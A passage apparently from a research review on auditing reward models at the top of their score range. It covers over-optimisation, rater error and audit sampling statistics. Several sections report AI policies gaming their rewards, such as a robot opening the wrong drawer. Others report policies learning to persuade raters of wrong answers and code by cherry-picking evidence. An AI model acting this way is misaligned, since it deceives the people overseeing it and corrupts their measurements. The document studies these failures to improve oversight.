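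The training results are better evidence that the top answers matter. Compared with refinement on one good pair, refinement on one great pair gave lower agreement on weak pairs, higher agreement on strong pairs, and a better policy on all six measures across general, health and finance prompts. This is consistent with the paper's theorem, which implies that strong pairs matter more. The last two rows of the table fit less well, because diverse pairs gave slightly lower agreement on strong pairs but again a better policy on all six measures. A difference of 1.3 points on 1,000 prompts could easily be chance, so this is weak counter-evidence, but the first comparison also rests on small differences.

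In longer runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained on the repeatedly refined, diverse rubrics kept their gains for much longer. Benchmark scores and win rates showed the same pattern, so GPT-4.1's preferences probably don't fully explain the result.

### Tasks with checkable outcomes

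In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) graded answers against answer keys, which avoids grader bias. They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a learned reward model to pick one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder maths problems and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They tried several reward models on GSM8K, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them.

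In one problem, Raymond has half as much laundry as Sarah, and the task is to find the difference between his amount and David's. One answer, written in neat numbered steps, halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got the wrong result, but the reward model scored it at the 99.8th percentile. When the reward model picks the best of 512 answers, about 64% of its picks come from above that percentile, so scoring mistakes in that range largely determine which answers users see.

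The same answer ignored an instruction to write the final number in a set format. If the marking depends on that format, some of the lost accuracy may come from correct answers in the wrong format. The published results don't separate these from wrong answers.

The researchers also tested whether the errors arise because reward models overrate answers unlike those they were trained on. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtracted its prediction error, a sign that an answer was unusual, from the reward model's score. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 rose to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the score and choosing the answer with the lowest prediction error did best, at 22.1%. These results support the explanation, although the method would also favour answers in the usual format.

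Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, show that a hack can become more common while real performance improves. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores images of the robot at work. The simulator recorded which drawer moved. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. The rate of wrong-drawer failures, in which the robot opened a different drawer, also rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the team instead used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

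This was not apparent from Robometer's overall accuracy. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Most failures made little progress and got low scores, and these easy cases dominated the average.

The exponential formula for the ideal policy explains why the hack grew. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the policy's overall average. Wrong-drawer failures had an average reward of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes became more common while low-scoring failures became rarer. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring outcomes dominate. In a simpler version of the experiment, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success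 fell.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. They label a sample of the starting policy's attempts and flag the reward model if a known kind of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it competes with. The check takes 120 to 512 labels, while one training run involves 5,040 attempts. Its predictions held in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. In a cube-stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

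This check samples from the whole score range, but a tail audit should have found the same problem with fewer labels. Wrong-drawer failures were almost as common as successes and had similar scores, so they probably made up close to half of the highest-scoring attempts, compared with 14% of all attempts. Either method works only if the person labelling notices which drawer the instruction named.

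### Whether ordinary accuracy is enough

If a reward model's overall accuracy already predicts how good a policy it will train, developers have less need to measure its accuracy on the highest-scoring answers separately. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using human votes on the final policies. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the team paired the highest-scoring answer with one drawn at random from the ranking. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's preference pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies with each other and with some models the team had not trained.

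Pairwise accuracy on a separate set of human votes was the best predictor of how well the policies performed, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures based on picking the best of 32 answers were weaker predictors, though they come closer to testing the reward model on its highest-scoring answers. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's accuracy on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit any subject the reward model judges poorly.

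With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy also scored best among many candidate measures, so the optimizer's curse applies to it. The DPO training used a fixed set of answers from the starting model, so the policy had little chance to find new hacks. The researchers suggest that the best-of-32 measures may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation. On coding problems, many of their reward models were already over-optimised within 32 samples.

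In later studies, how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts results depends on how the model is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts results from best-of-n sampling. For RLHF training, it found that it also matters whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between graders' accuracy on one benchmark and the performance of the policies trained with them, and 0.95 for a stricter score that also checks the graders' reasoning. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation.

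The clearest conflict with the 2024 result comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to judge short stories, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the stand-in grader. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the grader more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings from the grader. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the best policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached an Elo score of 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

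The judges' accuracy was measured on stories that people had written, but during the policy's training they had to judge its current output. That may explain why the more accurate judges did worse. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

These studies suggest that a team using best-of-n can learn most of what it needs from ordinary accuracy if it measures accuracy on its own policy's answers. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a less reliable guide for long training runs in which the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers.

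### What a stand-in grader cannot show

An experiment of this kind can't detect errors that the reward model and the stand-in grader share. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, the reward model and the grader share an error with a variance of 0.25, and the reward model has a separate error, also with a variance of 0.25. If true quality and the two errors are independent and normally distributed, answers that score 3 points above average will get grades averaging 2.5, but their true quality will average only 2. The experiment would find only half of the overestimate. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design, since reward models tend to resemble one another.

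The story-writing study may have this problem. Its stand-in grader was a verdict-only model from the same family as the judges, trained by the same method as the verdict-only judges. If such models favor the same kinds of machine-written story, the verdict-only judges had an advantage unrelated to quality. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different judge, and the result was inconclusive overall.

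Zhang and colleagues added a stronger model's answers to their preference model's training data, which GPT-4.1 had labelled. The resulting policy's win rate on health prompts, as judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, but its HealthBench score stayed at about 0.303. They concluded that the extra data had taught the preference model to favour superficial features that appeal to the judge.

A stand-in grader can also fail to reflect some human preferences. The one in the story-writing study was trained on Reddit votes and matched them on 79% of new pairs, but those stories were all written by people. The researchers did not check whether people would agree with it about stories written by their optimised policies. Stand-ins can also make a reward model look worse than it is. In *AlpacaFarm*, for example, the simulated raters underrated a policy that people liked.

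Gao and colleagues think the main limitation of their work is that they treat the labels as the truth. In real RLHF, people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A policy can exploit those mistakes too, and researchers won't detect this in an experiment where they assume the labels are correct.

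## When the raters are wrong

A tail audit compares a reward model's scores with raters' judgments, so it finds a mistake only if the raters don't make the same one. Every answer in the audit has a high score, so there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the answer is good and whether the raters think it is.

| Who is right about the answer | Example | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
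| Reward model and rater | A clear, accurate explanation that the rater approves | Agreement |
| Rater only | A polished educational game that turns out not to work when the rater plays it | Disagreement, which exposes the error |
| Reward model only | A correct answer that the rater rejects because it contradicts a popular belief | Disagreement, which looks like an error by the reward model |
| Neither | A well-written answer with a dead link that the rater doesn't click | Agreement, so the error stays hidden |

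A reward model can be right when a rater is wrong because it learns from thousands of votes, which averages out individual carelessness. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models chose the better answer 86% of the time on a set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. People averaged 75% on the same set in another team's test.

Averaging ratings doesn't remove mistakes that most raters make. The reward model learns these mistakes as if they were preferences, and training then pushes the policy towards answers that appeal to both the raters and the reward model. Suppose 90% of a starting model's answers are good, 9% contain obvious errors and 1% contain persuasive errors. Raters approve 10% of the answers with obvious errors and 80% of those with persuasive errors, so they miss 17% of the bad answers overall. Suppose also that the reward model scores obvious errors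 two points below good answers and persuasive errors one point above them. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy almost eliminates obvious errors, but persuasive errors rise to nearly 8% of its answers. The same raters now miss 78% of the bad answers.

Raters' false-positive rate, the share of bad answers they approve, can also rise when training has gone well. If the reward model scored persuasive errors the same as good answers, raters would approve 70% of the remaining bad answers, but training would have cut bad answers from 10% of the total to 1.3%. A higher false-positive rate is therefore alarming only if the policy still makes many mistakes.

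Raters and reward models share some biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that both favour long answers and answers that agree with the user. The preference for agreement is behind the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. The paper also lists overconfidence among the biases of reward models, and people seem to have a similar weakness. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed people hard trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time. In a separate test on exam questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. However, the participants were not rating complete answers, and it can be reasonable to trust a source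 that is right 85% of the time.

### Policies that fool their raters

The best-known experiment on this problem comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which measured people's judgments before and after RLHF. The researchers used two tasks with known answers, so they could tell when a rater was wrong.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy picked one of two options and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The second task used programming problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. Raters earned more for correct decisions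 and did not know which model had produced an answer.

The researchers trained policies on three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. The third was a verifier for programming that gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Reward used in training | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
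|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the policies more accurate, so the extra approval went largely to wrong answers. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates on questions that both the starting model and the trained policy got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Raters judging the policy trained on the task-specific reward did worse than chance, since tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%.

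Raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the programming result. The trained policy's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. One passed four of a rater's tests, which made the rater fully confident in it, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

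The programming verifier would probably have passed a conventional audit. The researchers designed it to imitate their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the raters' judgments, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between raters and actual correctness. An auditor who treated the agreement between two raters as the highest achievable score would have seen little room for improvement. When the researchers instead trained on actual correctness, the policies made fewer mistakes and the false-positive rate rose much less.

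### The dispute over that experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the blog track of a machine-learning conference, challenged the reading results. They found in the code that the reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, not the passage. The code also cut the passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the policy. In about 86–88% of examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. A policy can't learn to answer correctly from such examples, though it can learn to make its answers sound correct.

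Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

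The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain on the other two rewards. The programming experiment also cut inputs for roughly a third of the problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there. Their critique also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. Wen's team replied there that cutting long inputs is common outside the best-funded labs, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real raters have no time to check long texts.

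The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches policies to mislead people. It weakens the experiment less as evidence about audits, because audits are meant to catch badly flawed rewards. The reward models couldn't check the passage, but the raters could, and they still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The time limit is probably a major reason. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so in three minutes the raters could have read only a fifth of it.

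### What agreement between raters reveals

When auditors don't know the right answer, they often check whether raters agree with one another instead. Bai and colleagues, for example, agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each was right about 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement must also be about taste, where neither side is wrong.

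This figure comes from one 2022 project and covers typical pairs, not top-scoring ones. The team chose its crowdworkers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, not by how well they judged answers. At one stage, about 20 of them produced 80% of the data, so a habit shared by a few people could have shaped the reward model.

The reward model made three confident mistakes on the team's honesty comparisons, each time preferring a sophisticated but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. The worst involved the fluent answer with the wrong number of presidential electors. This hand-written answer probably differed from anything in the training data, so it is not evidence that policies often produce such answers. But the same crowdworkers might well have approved it in an audit, since the team did not expect them to check facts.

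Adding more raters corrects only some of their mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had crowdworkers judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among five or six of them was right 80.6% of the time. If raters made mistakes independently and the sentences were equally difficult, a majority vote among five would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to get the same sentences wrong.

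Raters may agree less on the output of stronger models, whose mistakes are subtler. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) draw this conclusion in *FFE-HALLU*, a study of Persian idioms and proverbs. They gave six language models the meaning of an idiom and asked for the idiom. Two native speakers then labelled each reply as correct, a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or an invented idiom.

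The study's figures don't support the conclusion. The two annotators agreed on 94.0% of replies by Qwen3-235B, the weakest model, and on 91.5% of replies by GPT-4.1, the strongest, which had the second-highest rate of the six. Qwen's rate is high partly by chance, because only 7% of its replies were correct. Two people who each accepted a random 7% of replies would agree 87% of the time. For GPT-4.1, with 60.5% correct, the same calculation gives 52%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.58 for Qwen, so by this measure the annotators agreed more about the stronger model. For translations of English idioms, kappa was highest for a mid-ranked model and again lowest for Qwen. The study used two annotators, one language and very short replies, so it can't establish how well raters judge long answers from strong models.

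Disagreement among raters also limits the use of automated judges. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces the UPHELD dataset. Professional scriptwriters wrote everyday dialogues, language models suggested the next turn, and five raters compared each suggestion with the scriptwriter's version. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

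| Agreement among the five raters | Average share of raters choosing the winning label | Judge with a five-point scale | Judge with yes/no verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agreed | 47% | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four agreed | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All agreed | 100% | 63% | 93% |

The last two columns show how often an automated judge matched the winning label. Both judges did best where people agreed, so a judge's accuracy on easy items is a poor guide to its accuracy on disputed ones. The difference is partly because the winning label means less when raters are split. On the five-point scale, the judge trailed the average rater by 13 percentage points where raters were most divided and by 37 where they were unanimous, so the results don't show that people are better than the judge on disputed items in particular. The dialogues cover topics such as recipes and trip planning, and the researchers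 did not select replies for high reward, so the percentages may not carry over to technical answers or to the top of the score range.

### Experts and more time

Domain experts are the obvious replacement for crowdworkers, and they are clearly more consistent on some tasks. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes conversations in which experts typically judged a reply to be dismissive of someone's feelings. In 48% of them, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The 48% depends on how many crowdworkers judged each conversation, because a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter.

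Expertise may not help with ambiguous answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, in three text-classification studies, other human coders disagreed with experts no more than they disagreed with one another. Experts agreed with each other on 93% of the texts that language models classified consistently, but on only 60% of the texts that the models disagreed about. Auditors can therefore use disagreement among models as a cheap way to find answers that need several opinions, though this won't find errors that all the models and experts share.

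Experts can also disagree on principle. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists used the same detailed rubric, but inter-rater reliability on its factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable reliability. They disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they held different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much the profession disagrees, but an average of their ratings could describe a reply that none of them would endorse. In such cases, an audit should report the disagreement.

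More time should help raters who could find the right answer but are too rushed to look for it. Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, but the answer key for their reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no limit, so careful readers can evidently answer these questions. Auditors can spend more time on each answer than people collecting training data can. At half an hour each, 300 answers would take 150 hours, about as much human work as Wen's whole study. At that pace, comparisons for the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would take at least 16,500 hours. But extra time won't help raters who use it to run more tests of the kind a policy has learned to pass.

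### Sources, critiques and known answers

Jain and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on tools. Even with web search, their raters were right only 75.1% of the time. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched for evidence and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The raters' majority verdict was right on 71.3% of those sentences. Sending them to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

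Accuracy reached 91.3% when raters could also see the evidence the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much, even on sentences where it was often wrong. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance did harm. The study took its correct answers from high-quality human raters, so it can't reveal mistakes those raters shared with everyone else. It selected sentences by the AI's uncertainty, whereas a tail audit selects answers by their scores. An AI fact-checker might be confidently wrong about some of those answers.

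*Show me the evidence* (2026) also found that people were no more likely to accept an AI's wrong advice when it came with an explanation tied to specific evidence than when it came with no explanation. The paper warns that cherry-picked evidence could still be highly persuasive. This is a concern for audits because Wen's trained policies learned to cherry-pick, quoting parts of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Evidence in an audit should therefore come from an independent search, not from the answer itself.

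A second model can also write a critique of each answer for the rater. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this with language models as judges. When a judge heard only the side defending an answer, most of its mistakes were approvals of wrong answers, the kind of mistake that hides errors from an audit. In 14 of 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats, such approvals made up at least 70% of all mistakes. Critics helped, but they invented flaws in 3% to 11% of cases on programming-contest problems. The experiments don't show whether people would benefit too. Jain and colleagues cite a discouraging result for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds bugs in code. The model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

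Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem of persuasion, and including even a few in training may help a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on its own judgments of its answers eventually learned to win approval for wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator known answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. The evaluator was a language model and the tasks involved reasoning, so this doesn't show that a few known answers would stop a policy from learning to win approval for bad advice or essays.

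Checking the final answer can also miss a bad method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that solve science problems by guessing a result and verifying it instead of deriving it. The paper includes an untested conjecture that training on final answers encourages this, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as a proper derivation. A developer who cares about the reasoning would still need someone to read it.

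### What ordinary raters can certify

Ordinary raters can expose a reward model that has drifted from what people like them want. They are good at noticing faults that anyone would see with a little effort, such as a game that doesn't work or a summary padded with repetition. For tone, style and clarity, their reaction may be the right standard if they resemble the people who will use the model.

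Raters' approval can be weak evidence that an answer is true, that a program works or that medical advice is safe. Suppose an audit covers 300 top-scoring answers, of which 30 are bad, and raters wrongly reject 10% of the good ones. Raters who approve 30% of the bad answers will reject about 48 answers in all, while a second group who approve 70% of them will reject about 36. Either group would reject about 30 answers, give or take five, in a batch of 300 good ones, so the second group could barely distinguish a batch with 10% bad answers from a batch with none.

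Auditors can measure this weakness by mixing in answers they know are wrong and counting how many the raters approve. These answers should come from the policy under audit. In Wen's reading task with the task-specific reward, raters approved 41% of the starting model's wrong answers but 65% of the trained policy's, so a check that used only the starting model's mistakes would have underestimated how often raters approved the trained policy's.

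## How to sample and size a tail audit

A tail audit has to oversample the highest-scoring answers, because even raters who catch every fault learn little from seeing only five of them. It also needs ordinary answers for comparison, and a record of each answer's chance of being sampled, so that auditors can still work out the fault rate over all answers. Survey statisticians solved most of these problems long ago, and several teams have recently adapted their methods to language models.

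### The steps of an audit

1. Auditors first fix one checkpoint of the policy, one version of the reward model and one set of prompts, because the upper tail depends on all three. Before anyone labels an answer, they write down what counts as a fault, where the score bands begin and what result would count as a decline.

2. The policy then answers each prompt many times, with the same sampling settings as in training, and the reward model scores every answer. Finding the top 1% for a prompt takes at least 100 answers, and comparing two top answers to the same prompt takes at least 200. In the worked case below, the policy writes 200 answers to each of 500 prompts.

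3. Auditors sort the answers into bands twice, once within each prompt and once over all prompts. The bands within prompts find the answers that best-of-n would return. The overall bands find prompts on which every answer scores too high. Coarse graders need wide bands. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 gave scores from 1 to 10 that separated only three levels of quality as people judged it.

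4. They draw a known fraction of each band at random. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking outsourced fine-tuning, uses a similar split: part of its budget goes to the most anomalous training steps and the rest to uniform draws from the steps not yet chosen. If an answer can enter the sample by two routes, its overall chance has to include both. With independent chances of 25% and 10%, it is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9, or 32.5%.

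5. They mix in controls: mid-range answers to the same prompts, answers from an earlier checkpoint in case a hack has spread to nearly everything the policy now writes, and a few answers known to be bad, which show how many faults the raters miss.

6. They shuffle everything and hide the scores, bands and checkpoints from the raters, who might otherwise defer to the reward model.

7. At least two raters judge the same answers or pairs independently, if not for the whole sample then for a random part of every band. Auditors should report both raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), for example, annotators agreed on 92% of 200 pairs, which became 0.84 after one such correction. On 183 of the pairs they agreed that the two answers were equivalent, so the figure says little about how well they could pick a winner.

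8. Finally, auditors compare fault rates between bands. To compare agreement, they match each top pair with a mid-range pair that has the same score gap, so that range restriction can't explain a difference.

### A worked case

Suppose 1,000 of the policy's 100,000 answers score in the top 1% for their prompts, and 15% of those are faulty, compared with 2% of the other 99,000. That makes 150 faulty answers at the top and 1,980 elsewhere, for an overall rate of 2.13%.

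A random sample of 500 answers would contain about five from the top band, of which an average of 0.75 would be faulty, and 47% of such samples would contain no faulty top-band answers. If auditors instead label 250 answers from the top band and 250 from the rest, they can expect to find about 37 faulty answers in the top band and five in the rest.

Together, that is 42 faults in 500 answers, or 8.4%, which is four times the true overall rate because half the sample came from the worst 1%. Auditors can undo the distortion by weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. They sampled a quarter of the top band, so each top answer stands for four. They sampled one in 396 of the others, so each of those stands for 396. The estimated number of faults is then

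37 × 4 + 5 × 396 = 2,128

or 2.1% of the 100,000 answers. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. As Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, explain, it is unbiased as long as every answer had some chance of selection and the auditors know what that chance was. An audit that looks only at the top band can't produce an overall rate at all.

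*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) used this design to check an automatic scorer by hand. Of the 84 outputs from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reviewers read all 23 in the group most likely to be positive, each weighted 1, and a random 20 of the remaining 61, each weighted 3.05. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) applies inverse-probability weights to rewards during training.

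The weights remove the bias but not the random error. One fault more or less among the 250 ordinary answers moves the overall estimate by 0.4 percentage points. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is 0.88 points for the even split and about 0.65 for a random sample of 500, so the even split measures the overall rate only as precisely as a random sample of about 270. In exchange for the precision that the other 230 labels would have added, the even split reduces the standard error for the top band from 16 points to 2.3.

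### Dividing the labels between bands

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels among bands. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) states it, each band gets labels in proportion to N·S, where N is the number of answers in the band and S is the standard deviation of their labels. Larger bands therefore get more labels, as do bands whose labels vary more. For a yes/no fault with rate p, S is √(p(1 − p)). *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, used the rule with error rates from earlier annotation and estimated that it could cut the annotation budget by about 24%.

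In the worked case, N·S is 1,000 × 0.357 for the top band and 99,000 × 0.14 for the rest. The top band's share is therefore 2.5%, or 13 of the 500 labels. That is more than the five it would get in a random sample but far fewer than 250. Under Neyman's rule, auditors who only want the overall fault rate have little reason to oversample the top band.

The split of labels changes if auditors want the fault rate among the answers that best-of-64 selects. About 47% of those answers come from the top 1% for their prompts. If the fault rate is even within each band, 8.2% of the selected answers will be faulty. To estimate that rate, auditors replace the band sizes in Neyman's rule with each band's share of the selected answers (47% and 53%), which raises the top band's quota to 349 labels.

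| Labels in the top 1% and in the rest | Standard error for all answers (true rate 2.1%) | Standard error for the top 1% (true rate 15%) | Standard error for best-of-64 (true rate 8.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 495, as in a random sample | 0.64 points | 16 points | 7.6 points |
| 13 and 487, best for all answers | 0.64 points | 9.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 250 and 250 | 0.88 points | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
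| 349 and 151, best for best-of-64 | 1.13 points | 1.9 points | 1.1 points |

The even split is almost as good as the ideal split for best-of-64 and better for the overall rate, so it is a sensible choice for a team that wants both estimates. Unlike Neyman's rule, it doesn't require auditors to know the fault rates in advance.

Guessing those rates from the scores is risky, particularly for a tail audit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested different sampling plans on datasets that people had already labelled in full. One dataset held 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, labelled for whether the cited evidence supported the answer. The researchers divided each system's answers into ten score bands and used the automatic scores to predict how much the human labels would vary in each. Compared with quotas proportional to band size,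 quotas based on these predictions lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems and raised it for six, with changes ranging from a 50% fall to a 72% rise.

The 72% rise came from a system whose highest-scoring band had scores close to 1. Such scores imply that nearly every answer is good, so the rule cut the band's quota from 25 labels to five. But people judged 23% of the band's answers unsupported. Fogliato and colleagues found the same failure on an image-recognition dataset, where the rule gave too few labels to images that the model had classified with very high confidence. A tail audit looks for confident errors like these, and a rule based on the scores directs raters away from them.

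Auditors could instead set the quotas from a small pilot, but this can make the confidence intervals unreliable. When Liu and colleagues did this and averaged all the labels in each band, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. If a pilot finds little variation in a band by chance, that band gets few further labels, and the pilot labels dominate its average. Using the pilot labels only for the answers they describe, and the later labels to estimate all the others, removes this bias, but that estimator had about 19% more mean squared error even when the quotas were proportional. For estimating an average, Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional quotas within score bands. A tail audit has a different aim, but its quotas can be just as simple if auditors fix them in advance.

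### How many labels an audit needs

To test whether agreement between the reward model and raters is lower at the top, auditors compare two percentages, p₁ for mid-range pairs and p₂ for top pairs. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a sample-size formula that, without any automated grades, reduces to the standard one:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

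Here n is the number of pairs in each band. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a drop from 75% to 65%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 326 pairs per band.

| Difference between the bands | Labels needed in each band |
|---|---|
| Agreement of 75% against 55% | 86 |
| Agreement of 75% against 65% | 326 |
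| Agreement of 75% against 70% | 1,248 |
| Fault rate of 2% against 15% | 70 to 90, depending on the test |

Detecting a drop in agreement half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. A difference in fault rates like the one in the worked case is much easier to detect than a modest drop in agreement, so auditors with a small budget should look for faults first.

To check whether the top pairs were harder for everyone, auditors can test whether the reward model's agreement with one rater fell further than a second rater's agreement with that same rater. If the two raters agree on 75% of pairs in both bands, this test could need up to about 620 pairs per band, with two votes on each. The worked case has only 500 top pairs, one pair of top answers for each of its 500 prompts.

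If raters find no faults in a sample of n answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. For 300 answers the bound is about 1%, because if the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no faults would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Drug-safety researchers use the rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 answers are about medicine, the bound for medical answers is roughly 10%.

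*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a report that it found none. The same applies to audits. If raters catch only 35% of faults, as in one of Wen's reading experiments, the true fault rate at which an audit has a 5% chance of finding none rises from 1% to 2.8%. Auditors can estimate this correction using the known bad answers from step 5.

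### Combining human labels with automated grades

A language model can grade every answer in the pool for little money, but its grades may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small human sample to correct that bias. For an average, the estimate is

average automated grade over all answers + average of (human label − automated grade) over the labelled answers

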